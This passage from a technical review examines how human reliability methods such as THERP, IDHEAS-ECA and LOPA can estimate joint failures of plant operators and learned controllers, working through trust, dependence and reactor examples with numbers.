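The simplest way to adapt these methods is to add performance shaping factors. *Report 5*, an online summary from 2026 about AI-assisted nuclear plants, proposes four: the system's reliability, how well the operator's trust matches that reliability, the quality of communication between operator and system, and whether the recommendation is correct. It gives only illustrative values for them. IDHEAS-ECA already has a factor for transparency, but an analyst would still need a weight for a learned controller that moves valves in unfamiliar ways.

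The correctness of a recommendation does not work as a performance shaping factor, because it determines which response counts as an error. If the recommendation is right, the error is to reject it, and if it is wrong, the error is to follow it. A reliability factor has the same weakness as the STA score. If engineers improve an adviser and operators come to trust it more, one error becomes rarer and the other more common, as in this invented example:

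| Error | Before the improvement | After the improvement | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a correct recommendation | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Following a wrong recommendation | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |

The analyst needs two separate human failure events, one for when the system's recommendation is correct and one for when it is wrong. The system's reliability determines how often each situation arises. *Report 5* proposes the same split, with one branch for whether the recommendation is correct and another for whether the operator follows it. An analyst who uses this split should add a reliability multiplier only after checking that the multiplier represents a separate effect on the operator.

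The factors in IDHEAS-ECA all have weights of at least one, so they can raise the probability of error above the base value but cannot lower it. An analyst can credit a good adviser only indirectly, for example by treating the task as less complex or by allowing for recovery. In SPAR-H, by contrast, an analyst can use a multiplier below one for unusually good displays.

### New failure modes

*Human Reliability Analysis*, a page on the same website, lists three new human failure events: following wrong advice, overriding correct advice and failing to notice that a language model has invented something. The third overlaps with the first. An operator who opens a bypass valve because an assistant invented that step has both followed wrong advice and failed to notice the invention, so a risk assessment should count the error only once.

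*Report 5* classifies new failure modes by mental function. It treats automation bias as a failure of decision-making, fatigue from too many alerts as a failure of detection, and confusion about what the system is doing as a failure of understanding. This gives analysts a useful checklist, but automation bias does not belong to just one function. In the AutoCAMS experiments, accepting a wrong diagnosis without looking at the contrary readings was closer to a failure of detection, while looking at them but discounting them was closer to a failure of understanding.

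With ATHEANA, a third NRC method, the analyst looks for situations that make a wrong action look right to the operator. At the reactor, such a situation would be a more reactive feed combined with a controller that reports normal operation. ATHEANA is therefore well suited to finding commission errors, but the analyst still has to estimate how often an operator would make them.

### The system as a crew member

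Another proposal is to treat the learned system as a member of the crew and analyse its interaction with the operator as teamwork. *Report 5* describes IDHEAS-ECA as the most natural method for this because of its "teamwork" function, but the method has no such function. Its fifth function covers coordination between separate teams, such as a control room and a field crew, while communication within a crew falls under the other four.

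In *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025), Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic, invented two scenarios of a leaking steam generator tube in a nuclear plant and applied the IDHEAS-ECA method to them. Two experts on the method corrected the analysis. The scenarios were technically coherent, but the analysis left out required steps, mixed in terms from other methods and named "dominant" failure modes without calculating any probabilities. Later models may do better, but the case shows that a flawed reliability analysis can look convincing to someone who does not know the method well.

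An analyst could still treat the controller as a second team and use the fifth function, or treat it as a crew member and consider its influence on each of the other four. Either way, the analyst risks crediting it with checks it does not make. A colleague who sees the reactor temperature rising may ask the operator about it. The controller in the example keeps reporting normal operation, so it provides no independent check and may make the operator less likely to seek one.

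### The shortage of data

*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce high-quality data and continued reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations. Most SPAR-H multipliers derive from THERP, a 1983 method. IDHEAS-ECA uses a newer and larger database, but *Human Reliability Analysis* reports that no measured error rates exist for nuclear operators who work with language-model advisers.

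Training records and simulators could supply some of the missing figures. The NRC uses SACADA, a database of how crews perform in training scenarios, and experiments with licensed operators at the Halden project in Norway. It also runs its own simulator programme, which Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*. The programme uses novices as well as formerly licensed operators and other people with nuclear expertise. Its methods are meant to support research on two gaps in particular, errors of commission and the effect of one error on the next.

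Real crews can solve the same problem in many ways, which makes their performance hard to compare. To reduce this difficulty, the NRC programme has a former operator on the research team play the crew's supervisor and keep the sessions similar. This also removes some of the variation that an analyst would want to measure.

The two experiments in the volume compared degrees of automation while three-person crews worked through simulated emergency procedures. The automation either needed the operator's consent before it acted or acted unless the operator intervened. The second arrangement sometimes made responses faster, but it did not consistently reduce workload and in some scenarios increased it, particularly in simpler tasks.

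Participants' trust in the automation did not differ significantly overall between the two arrangements, but their general inclination to trust automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they used and rated it. Watkins and colleagues suggest that people who expect automation to be perfect may respond to it differently than others do. A single trust multiplier for all operators would hide such differences. The experiments did not measure how often operators miss a learned controller's errors.

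Measuring the probability of operator error directly would take many people. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, researchers need about 300 trials without an operator error. They can't easily run many trials with the same person, because after the controller's first failure the operator knows that it can fail. To measure how operators respond to the first failure after months of good performance, researchers can test each operator only once, so 300 trials require 300 operators.

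Larger effects can be detected with fewer operators. Researchers need about 80 operators in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between error probabilities of 20% and 40%. The laboratory results suggest that over-reliance may have an effect of this size. A useful first experiment could therefore give one group a controller that had worked for weeks and another group a controller that had visibly failed, then compare how many operators in each group miss the same new error.

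### Separate or joint analysis

Researchers disagree about whether better factors and data would be enough. Bye asks whether analysts can study the AI and the human separately or must treat them as one system. He thinks most modern methods remain usable because they start from the human, but *Report 5* states that no standard method can model the interaction without modification.

In Bye's favour, an analyst can include the system's state in the definition of the human failure event. For the reactor, the event could be "the operator does not override a controller that cools too little, shows no fault and has worked well for six months". Nothing in IDHEAS-ECA prevents this, and the NRC describes the method as technology neutral.

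Factors may not have separate effects. In the 1993 flight-simulation experiment, constantly reliable automation led people to miss more failures only when they had other tasks. An analyst who uses one weight for reliable automation and another for multitasking would wrongly predict some harm from reliable automation even when people have no other tasks. In *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, Groth used statistical analysis to identify combinations of factors that together make errors more likely than their separate effects would suggest. Analysts can include such combinations in an existing method only if they have data on them.

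Analyzing the controller and its operators separately makes it easy to combine estimates that assume different conditions. Suppose software engineers estimate that the controller makes one dangerous error in 100,000 hours. Human reliability analysts run simulator sessions in which the controller fails every week, and they find that operators miss 10% of the failures. Multiplying the two rates gives one missed error in a million hours. But the 10% was measured on operators of a much less reliable controller, who have more reason to stay alert.

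In 2023, Vincent Paglioni, Camille Levine and colleagues at the University of Maryland presented *Why do Human-Machine Teams Fail* at the American Nuclear Society's conference *13th Nuclear Plant Instrumentation, Control & Human-Machine Interface Technologies*. The paper studies the failure mechanisms of the operator and machine as a pair. In equipment reliability, a leak is a failure mode and corrosion is a mechanism that causes it. By analogy, an operator's failure to override the controller would be the mode, and a gradual decline in checking could be the mechanism. An engineer who knows the mechanism can judge whether a remedy will work, which is difficult to do from only a multiplier on the error probability.

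In the same session, a group led by Jooyoung Park of Idaho National Laboratory combined a systems-theoretic hazard analysis with human reliability analysis. A similar combination at the reactor could define the human failure events from beliefs found in an STPA study, such as "the controller will recover by itself".

Joint measurements of the operator and the controller are easier to justify than completely new methods. Analysts can describe the reactor operator's possible errors with IDHEAS-ECA, provided they define each error for a particular state of the controller. They cannot obtain the probabilities by testing the controller and the operator separately, because the operator's vigilance depends on the controller's performance record. The probabilities have to come from data on operators who supervise that controller, or one with a similar record, and analysts would have to review these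 probabilities each time the controller is retrained.

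## When the operator and the learned system fail together

To complete the risk assessment of the example reactor, analysts need to know how often the controller makes an error that the operator fails to correct. Suppose that about 50 deliveries of feed a year need a different cooling flow. The controller sets too little cooling for 1 in 100 of these deliveries. For 1 in 20, an operator running the reactor alone would not recognise the problem in time. Multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure for 1 delivery in 2,000.

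This is correct only if the operator is no more likely to miss a problem when the controller has erred than at other times. That is doubtful at the reactor. The controller and the alarm use the same temperature sensor, so a falsely low reading causes a controller error and keeps the alarm silent. The operator usually sees the controller's setting before forming a view, and the setting may anchor that view. The operator may also have no experience with a feed that is new to the controller.

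Unfamiliar feed alone can have a large effect. Suppose 1 delivery in 50 is of an unfamiliar kind. The controller errs on 40% of these and on 0.2% of the rest, which still averages about 1 in 100. The operator misses the problem in 50% of the unfamiliar deliveries and 4% of the rest, or about 1 in 20 overall. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of delivery, the joint failure probability is

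0.02 × 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.002 × 0.04 = 0.0041

This is eight times the result of multiplying the averages.

### The THERP formulas

Analysts call this link between failures "dependence". The most widely used formulas for it come from THERP, a method Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published in 1983. They convert k, the probability that a person fails a task considered by itself, into the probability of failure when the preceding task has already failed. The table applies them to the reactor, with k = 0.05 and a controller that errs on 1 delivery in 100.

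| Dependence | Formula | Operator misses the controller's error | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 5% | 0.0005 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 9.8% | 0.0010 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 19% | 0.0019 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 53% | 0.0053 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0.01 |

All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)·k, where a is 0, 5%, 14%, 50% or 100%. One interpretation is that the operator is certain to miss a fraction a of the controller's errors and misses the rest at the usual rate, k. In the example with unfamiliar feed, a is 38%.

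When dependence is high, making the operator better at the task in general hardly reduces the joint failure probability. If k fell from 0.05 to 0.001, that probability would fall only from 0.0053 to 0.0050. Engineers would reduce it far more by removing the cause of the dependence, for example by giving the alarm its own sensor.

THERP was designed for successive human actions, so applying it to a controller and an operator is an analogy. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that THERP's values for *a* also had no documented basis. They estimated *a* from the errors of students who started up a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for the eight listed pairs of actions range from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level.

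Those estimates are probably too high. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and in every pair at least one student failed both actions. Yang and Park also assumed that students would fail an action 1 time in 1,000 if there were no dependence, but students failed one of the actions in a third of trials. Using a third as the base rate for that action lowers one estimate from 53% to 30%.

### Calculating dependence from its causes

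An analyst using THERP picks a level by judging how closely the tasks are related. The NRC's newer method requires the analyst to name the cause. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, list five possible links between two human failures: the same function or system, closeness in time, the same people, the same location and the same procedure. For each link, the analyst considers how the first failure changes the conditions for the second. In the quick version of the method, each such change has a probability d, and

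P = 1 − (1 − k)·(1 − d₁)·(1 − d₂)…

The method covers pairs of human failures, but an analyst could use its values for the reactor. If the controller's error gives the operator a wrong picture of the situation, d is 0.3. If the error also makes the situation ambiguous, a second value of 0.2 applies. The probability that the operator misses the error is then 0.47, close to the value for high dependence in THERP. Milder ratings, 0.05 for a biased picture and 0.01 for less obvious cues, give a probability of 0.11. The result still depends on the ratings, but an engineer can see from them what to change.

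A lack of time can also make the second failure certain. If the controller has hidden a failing pump, the operator needs 18 minutes to respond but has only 15, so the method sets the probability of failure to 1. The NRC's *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), a Federal Register notice, asked for public comments on the guidance by January 2026.

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, presented another method at the PSAM 18 conference. A Bayesian network links events to their causes and updates the probability of each when new evidence arrives. Cheng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of dependence:

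- **Sequential:** one action is needed only after a particular outcome of another. The reactor's operator has to correct the cooling only if the controller gets it wrong.
- **Static causal:** two failures share a cause, so one failure is evidence that the cause is present. In the example with unfamiliar feed, a controller error raises the probability that the feed is unfamiliar from 2% to 80%.
- **Dynamic causal:** the first failure changes the conditions for the second, for instance by adding stress or using up time.

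The worked example from Cheng and colleagues covers only failures that share a cause. In it, a crew must open relief valves by hand after a nuclear plant loses all AC power. Because the crew communicated successfully, the network lowers the probability that stress or poor teamwork is present. The chance of operating the wrong component then falls by 2%, from 0.000457 to 0.000447. The fall should be even smaller, because Cheng and colleagues divide by 1 instead of 0.987, the probability of successful communication, which Bayes' rule requires.

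On the same figures, a communication failure would be much stronger evidence of high stress, raising its probability from 33% to 79%. The paper does not work through that case, which matters more for a risk assessment. *Improving the Foundational Knowledge of Dependency in Human Reliability Analysis*, a University of Maryland dissertation on teams of operators and machines, argues that the field has no sound framework for dependence.

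### An event tree for the reactor

An event tree starts with an event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. At the reactor, the tree starts with the 50 deliveries a year and branches at the controller, the operator and the shutdown system, which fails 1 time in 100.

| Controller | Operator | Shutdown system | Outcome | Zero dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
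| Right | Not needed | Not needed | Normal operation | 49.5 times a year | 49.5 times a year |
| Wrong | Corrects it | Not needed | A little lost product | Once in 2 years | Once in 4 years |
| Wrong | Misses it | Works | Emergency stop | Once in 40 years | Once in 4 years |
| Wrong | Misses it | Fails | Vessel may burst | Once in 4,000 years | Once in 380 years |

High dependence makes the worst outcome about ten times as frequent, even though the controller and the shutdown system are just as reliable. Plant managers could notice the change in the third row long before an accident. Emergency stops every few years would suggest that the operator is catching too few of the controller's errors.

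Without the learned controller, the operator would set the cooling by hand and miss 1 delivery in 20. The shutdown system would have to act about 2.5 times a year, and the vessel might burst once in 40 years. On these figures, the learned controller makes the reactor safer even with complete dependence, because the vessel might then burst only once in 200 years.

That advantage could disappear if the operator overrides the controller when it is right. With high dependence, the controller is no better than manual operation once the operator wrongly reduces the cooling after 4.5% of its correct settings.

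The result also depends on what the learned system replaces. Suppose the reactor already had a conventional controller that also erred on 1 delivery in 100 but signalled its faults, so that the operator's misses were independent of the controller's errors. A learned controller with high dependence would have to err about ten times less often to be as safe.

### Layer of protection analysis

Many chemical companies use a simpler calculation, layer of protection analysis (LOPA), instead of building an event tree for every scenario. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, published the standard guide in 2001. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the event that starts the accident by the failure probability of each independent protection layer. A safeguard counts as such a layer only if neither the starting event nor the failure of another safeguard can stop it from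 working. The analyst then compares the result with the frequency the company will accept.

The usual value for an operator's response to an alarm is 0.1, which means that the operator is assumed to fail 1 time in 10. With this value, the reactor's result is

0.5 controller errors a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year

or once in 2,000 years. If the company accepts a burst vessel no more than once in 10,000 years, the reactor needs more protection.

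For this operator, who alone would miss 1 problem in 20, the usual credit covers low dependence but not moderate or high dependence. With high dependence, the calculation understates the accident frequency by a factor of five. The credit also depends on conditions, each of which the reactor can fail to meet.

| Condition for the credit | How the reactor can fail it |
|---|---|
| The alarm does not depend on whatever started the accident | The shared temperature sensor reads low, so the controller cools too little and no alarm sounds |
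| The alarm calls for a definite action | The operator first has to judge whether the controller will recover by itself |
| The operator has enough time | The cooling valve is already fully open, so the response takes too long |
| The plant trains for the response and tests it | Engineers have retrained the controller since the last drill, and it now behaves differently |

Supervision without an alarm should get no credit, because the operator has no definite signal to act on. An operator's approval of an adviser's recommendations should not count as a separate layer if the operator relies on the adviser to judge them. An analyst also should not count the operator twice, once for supervising the controller and once for responding to the alarm, because an operator who wrongly believes that the controller is coping is likely to fail at both.

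The shutdown system is not fully independent either. It has its own sensor, but it uses the same cooling valve as the controller and the operator. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the sequences that reach the shutdown system began with a stuck valve, and that stopping the feed alone prevents an accident in half of those. The shutdown system's failure probability then rises from 1% to about 3.5%.

### Is an imperfect AI a good second check?

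Radpour's position paper *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (February 2026) argues for pairing people with moderately accurate AI. It objects to a laboratory-safety test whose creators considered models unsafe if they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that a person who finds 80% of hazards would miss 6% with the help of an AI that finds 70%, provided their errors are at most weakly correlated. AI does not get tired or grow used to bad practice, so its errors should differ from a person's.

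The 6% comes from multiplying 20% by 30%, which assumes that the errors are independent and that the person acts on every hazard the AI finds. Radpour calls uncritical deference to a wrong AI the most dangerous case but doesn't include it in the calculation. The paper contains no new data.

In the flight-task experiment, students missed 3% of events without an aid and 41% when the aid failed to announce them, which gives an estimate of 39% for a.

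*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool. The endoscopists were wrong in 23% of cases before seeing the tool's answers, and the tool was wrong in 27%. Both were wrong in 13% of cases, compared with the 6% expected if their errors were independent, so some lesions were evidently hard for both.

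Seeing the AI's answer increased the dependence. When the AI was wrong, the endoscopists were wrong 48% of the time on their own and 58% of the time in their final decisions. The dependence *a*, in THERP's terms, rose from 32% to 46%. In an X-ray study with a real AI system, by contrast, the AI's errors were almost independent of the doctors' initial errors. But that study was much smaller, and its 288 recorded decisions do not match the seven doctors and 12 images described in the paper.

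The table recalculates Radpour's three examples with an a of 40%, about the level in the flight task and among the endoscopists.

| Hazards found by the person and the AI | Missed by the person alone | Missed by both, independent | Missed by both, 40% dependence | Missed by both, complete dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 20% | 8% | 21% | 40% |
| 80% and 70% | 20% | 6% | 16% | 30% |
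| 50% (tired) and 70% | 50% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

The claim therefore holds best for a tired person, who gains from the AI even with complete dependence. For an alert person, the benefit is much smaller than Radpour calculates, and it disappears with the weakest AI. None of the estimates of dependence comes from a control room, so which column applies to a plant is unknown. Radpour is right, though, that accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether a system makes the work safer.

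### When the pair does better than either alone

Campagner and colleagues also derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a person and an AI together to be more accurate than either alone, assuming that the final decision follows the two whenever they agree. The person must overrule more of the AI's wrong answers than its right ones, which makes the pair more accurate than the AI. Deferring to the AI must also correct more of the person's answers than it makes wrong, which makes the pair more accurate than the person.

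The first condition is hard to meet when the system is very accurate. With high dependence, the reactor's operator catches just under half of the controller's errors, which is one caught error in about 210 deliveries. Supervision then improves accuracy only if the operator wrongly overrides fewer than about 1 in 210 correct settings.

The final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who did not correct enough of its errors to make up for the correct answers they overruled. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

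The counts in the four studies suggest a different explanation, that clinicians lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. In a study of bleeding risk, the clinician was initially right and the AI wrong in 485 cases, and the clinician kept the right answer in 410 of them. But in the 1,025 cases where the AI was right and the clinician initially wrong, the clinician adopted the right answer only 376 times. The other three studies have the same pattern.

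A plant would struggle to check these conditions because it would need a record of the operator's own judgement from before the controller acted, and operators who supervise a controller seldom make one.

Designers could try to reduce dependence by training a system to be right where people tend to be wrong. Amin, Yin and Khanna warn in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) that people may then trust it less and ignore it when they most need it. In their model, people follow their own judgement when confident. When unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them when they are confident.

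Suppose a person is right in half of the cases they feel unsure about, and in those cases follows an AI's advice as often as the AI agrees with their confident judgements. One AI is right in 90% of the unsure cases but agrees with only 70% of the confident judgements. Another is right in 80% and agrees with 95%. The person would be right in 78% of the unsure cases with the first AI and 78.5% with the second, even though the first AI is more accurate in those cases.

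Amin and colleagues propose switching between two models, one trained to agree with people where they are confident and one trained to help where they are not. In tests that combined real data on people's accuracy and confidence with the team's model of reliance, switching raised joint accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI. Switching could be dangerous at the reactor, because an operator who is confident that the temperature rise is an ordinary disturbance would get advice from the model trained to agree.

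## Models in which trust and workload change over time

In the event tree for the example reactor, the operator had the same chance of missing the controller's error at every delivery. Real operators check less after months without a visible failure and more after one failure. During an upset, their workload can change from one minute to the next.

A fixed probability that the operator misses an error ignores the effect of recent errors, and the result can be badly wrong. Suppose the operator misses 60% of the controller's errors after a long quiet period, but only 10% in the weeks after an error is discovered. Every error is discovered, because the shutdown system stops the reactor if the operator misses it. If five errors occur two years apart, the operator misses three of them on average. If all five occur in one fortnight, because a supplier sends five loads of unfamiliar feed, the operator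 misses 0.6 + 4 × 0.1, or one on average. An analyst who used 60% throughout would expect three missed errors in both cases.

Errors of learned systems may well cluster in time. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied records of AI agents that write software or carry out other computer tasks. Models that used recent errors predicted later ones better than models that ignored them. The evidence is exploratory, with only 52 errors in the coding sessions used for testing, and coding differs greatly from process control. Yan and colleagues also calculate when a person should take over from such an agent, but they assume that the supervisor sees each error as it happens, which the reactor's operator does not.

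### A trust equation

Lee and Moray, who ran the pasteurisation experiments, also wrote an equation for how trust changes from one trial to the next. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give it in this form:

T(t) = φ₁·T(t−1) + A₁·P(t) + A₁·φ₂·P(t−1) + A₂·F(t) + A₂·φ₃·F(t−1) + a(t)

T is trust at the end of trial t. P is the system's performance, and F is 1 if a fault occurred and 0 if not. The constant φ₁ sets how much of the earlier trust carries over, and A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults. A₂ is negative because faults lower trust. The constants φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous trial's performance and fault still count, and a(t) is random noise.

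The table shows the values the equation gives over the course of one fault, using invented constants (φ₁ = 0.7, A₁ = 2, A₂ = −2, φ₂ = φ₃ = 0.5) and no noise.

| Trial | Performance | Fault | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | No | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | Yes | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | No | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | No | 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | No | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | No | 7.9 |
| 6 | 0.9 | No | 8.3 |

Trust keeps falling in trial 2, although the system is working again, because the previous fault and the poor performance still lower it. After that, the gap between trust and 9 shrinks by 30% in each trial.

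With these constants, an operator's trust after ten good trials is almost the same as after a thousand, so the equation cannot represent a decline in checking over six months. Raising φ₁ to 0.98 and treating each day as a trial would make trust build up over about six months, but trust would then take just as long to recover from a fault, because one constant controls both speeds. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues argue for models with several timescales, which would remove this restriction.

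The equation also has to use the faults the operator notices. When the reactor's controller cools too little and reports no fault, F stays at 0 and trust stays at 9.

### From trust to reliance

Lee and Moray chose the constants that made the equation best reproduce trust ratings from their simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray assumed, without testing, that the influences add together. They also doubt that the equation applies outside that experiment.

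A model that reproduces ratings may still be poor at predicting what people do. Trust and reliance generally rise together, but the strength of the link varies widely, and workload and risk also affect whether people use automation. A later model by Gao and Lee therefore adds the operator's confidence in their own skill:

trust = (1 − s)·previous trust + s·belief in the automation's capability + noise

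Self-confidence follows the same formula, using the operator's belief in their own capability. The constant s sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The operator prefers automatic control when trust exceeds self-confidence. An operator with a self-confidence of 7 and the trust values in the table would switch to manual control after trial 1 and back after trial 4. In practice, they might stay in manual longer, because someone running the process by hand sees little of what the controller would have done.

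Gao and Lee's model reproduces this kind of inertia and the non-linear relationship that experiments had found between trust, self-confidence and reliance. Reproducing known patterns is an easier test than predicting the decisions of new people. Neither model provides an error probability for a plant operator.

### Displays that adapt to the operator

Software that estimates trust and workload during operation could show more evidence to an operator who trusts it too much and less to one who is overloaded. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system, built as a partially observable Markov decision process. In this model, the software cannot measure trust and workload directly, so it estimates them from what it can measure and chooses the action with the best expected result.

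In their online experiment, participants searched 45 simulated buildings for gunmen with advice from a robot. Wearing heavy armour added 7 seconds per building. Light armour added 3 seconds, plus a 20-second penalty if gunmen were present. The robot recommended heavy or light armour and was right 70% of the time. Its display had three levels of detail: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a danger reading, or both of these with seven thermal images that participants could judge for themselves.

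The researchers fitted the model to data from 196 people. Trust and workload could each be high or low. The model estimated trust from whether people followed the advice, and workload from how long they took to respond. The starting probability of high trust was 87%. People with high trust followed the advice 98% of the time, and people with low trust almost never did, so a single rejection at the start would lower that probability to about 13%.

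The thermal images were usually the display most likely to move people from high trust to low, probably because they exposed wrong advice. They were also the most likely to keep workload high. The danger reading was less likely to keep workload high than the bare recommendation, which may have left people puzzling over what to do. The best display therefore depends on the person's current trust and workload. Akash and colleagues tested three adaptive policies against a fixed display and report that adapting the display can improve joint performance.

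Trust in this model is almost the same as agreement, however, and people can disagree for reasons other than distrust. When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen. Following the advice added 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. A participant who knew the robot's error rate but had no images should have rejected that advice every time. The participants did not know the rate, but many may have been cautious for this reason.

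The method also needs frequent decisions. In the game, the software had 45 observations per person, but the reactor's operator may go for weeks without accepting or rejecting anything.

### A small network for the reactor

A Bayesian network can combine trust and workload with other evidence about the operator. In the simplest version for the reactor, which uses invented probabilities, trust and workload both affect whether the operator checks the cooling, and a check always reveals the controller's error.

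| Trust | Workload | Chance that the operator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 90% |
| Low | High | 60% |
| High | Low | 50% |
| High | High | 10% |

Suppose trust is high 80% of the time and workload is high 25% of the time, independently of each other. The operator then misses 51.5% of errors on average, and 80% when a burst of alarms shows that workload is high. The network can also be used to infer workload from the operator's behaviour. If the operator has not checked the cooling, the chance that workload is high rises from 25% to 39%.

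To follow changes over time, an analyst makes a copy of the network for each minute and links each copy to the next, so that trust and workload depend on their previous values. Adding decisions and their costs turns it into a dynamic influence diagram. The program then chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h)·P(h | evidence)

Here h stands for each possible state of affairs, and U is the value of taking action a in that state.

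Suppose the software must decide whether to prompt the operator to check the cooling. It estimates the chance of a controller error at 1 in 1,000, and a missed error costs €1 million on average.

| Workload | Errors missed, without and with prompt | Expected saving | Cost of interrupting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42% → 10% | €320 | €20 | Prompt |
| High | 80% → 40% | €400 | €500 | Stay silent |

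The software does not prompt the operator when they are most likely to miss the error, because an interruption at that point delays the response to other alarms. If an interruption actually cost €300, the software should prompt in both cases. The choice depends on this cost, which few plants have measured.

The decision aid in the formaldehyde experiment was a dynamic influence diagram, but it represented the plant and not the operator's trust. Mietkiewicz and colleagues designed it for an operator who makes correct decisions on the information available. It detected faults by looking for readings that rarely occur together:

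conflict = log(product of the separate probabilities / joint probability)

If automatic control is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 6% of the time, but both are true only 1% of the time, the ratio is 0.95 × 0.06 / 0.01 = 5.7. Its logarithm is positive, so the program searches for a fault that would explain the combination.

Such diagrams divide each measurement into intervals, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn that fine intervals make the probability tables too large to compute in time. Adding three levels of trust and three of workload to a table would make it nine times as large, and someone would have to find probabilities for all the new entries.

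### Stepping plant, controller and operator forward together

The basic idea of dynamic probabilistic risk assessment is to simulate the process and its operator step by step, which avoids some of these tables. In each step of a few seconds, the program calculates the reactor's new temperature, then the controller's new valve setting. A simulated operator looks at one part of the screen, revises its estimate of what is happening and either acts or waits. The analyst runs the simulation thousands of times with random variation and counts how many runs reach the shutdown limit.

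The main advantage of these models is that each part can change in response to the others. The table shows how much this could matter at the reactor, where the operator has ten minutes after the alarm to take over.

| Simulated operator | Chance of taking over in each minute | Too late |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the controller to recover throughout | 5% | 60% |
| Loses confidence in it after five minutes | 5%, then 20% | 25% |
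| Loses confidence, but other alarms take up time | 5%, then 10% | 46% |

All three descriptions are plausible, and the simulation cannot show which is right. The rates have to come from people.

Running a simulation more times does not reduce the uncertainty in its inputs. If one of 20 operators in an experiment makes an error, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere between 0.1% and 25%. An analyst who puts 5% into a simulation and runs it 10,000 times will get a result that looks accurate to within half a percentage point.

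### Operators built from a theory of the mind

Some researchers hope to obtain the missing rates from the simulated operator. This would work only if the simulated operator failed about as often as real operators do on tasks that its designers did not use to tune it.

ACT-R is a theory of human thinking in the form of software. It stores facts in a memory that can fail to retrieve them, represents skills as if-then rules, and has modules that move simulated eyes and hands. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators’ performance in process industries* (Balaji, Shahab and colleagues, 2023) uses it to model an operator who supervises a simulated reactor and distillation column. The model has 48 rules. When an alarm sounds, the simulated operator finds the disturbed measurement, opens a trend plot, tries a valve and remembers whether that worked. The simulated operator has two minutes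 before the plant shuts down automatically.

The model succeeded in about 82% of 426 trials. To validate it, the researchers compared its gaze with that of people who had done 110 similar tasks. The model and the people both looked back and forth between the trend plot and the correct valve control more often while acting than while diagnosing, although the percentages differed. The model showed the same pattern in trials it failed, so the pattern is little help in predicting whether an operator will succeed.

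The comparison provides even less evidence about diagnosis. Before each task, the screen showed the human participants what the disturbance would be and which control action to use, whereas the model had to learn this by trial and error. The researchers did not compare how often the people and the model failed. The model also handles only one disturbance at a time, and it does not supervise a learned controller whose advice it could rely on or reject.

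### NuHF-Claw: updating the error probability during operation

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, Tsinghua University, April 2026) puts a virtual operator built with ACT-R into a system meant to run during plant operation. An older tool, HUNTER, also couples a virtual operator to a nuclear plant simulator, but analysts have to program the operator's tasks by hand, whereas NuHF-Claw uses a language model to write that code.

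A neural network first identifies the plant fault. The ACT-R model then estimates how long the operator will need, which gives the probability of acting too late. Meanwhile, a language model applies IDHEAS-ECA to estimate the probability of a mistake. A Bayesian network combines the two probabilities. If the risk is low, the software may help the operator navigate the screens. If it is high, the software can only suggest actions, with an explanation, for the operator to approve.

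This rule stops the software from acting alone in a risky situation, but it also requires approval from an operator whom the software has just rated as likely to make a mistake. An overloaded operator may approve a suggestion without checking it. The estimate can also arrive late, because the language model takes up to 150 seconds, a quarter of the time the reactor's operator has to decide.

The validation involved only three graduate students, who each carried out shutdown procedures on a full-scale simulator for 20 to 40 minutes. Three such sessions would produce at most two hours of data, but Xiao and colleagues report about three hours and later mention six participants. They say that the predicted times closely matched the recorded mouse movements and that questionnaires supported the workload estimates. The students ticked off each step on a card, which eliminated omission errors, so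 the sessions could not test predictions of those errors.

According to the abstract, the experiment showed NuHF-Claw restricting unsafe recommendations, but the results include no count of restricted recommendations and no comparison of operators with and without the system. The system may predict how long a procedure takes, but nobody has shown that it predicts or prevents errors.

### TEAM-SimHRA: crews played by language models

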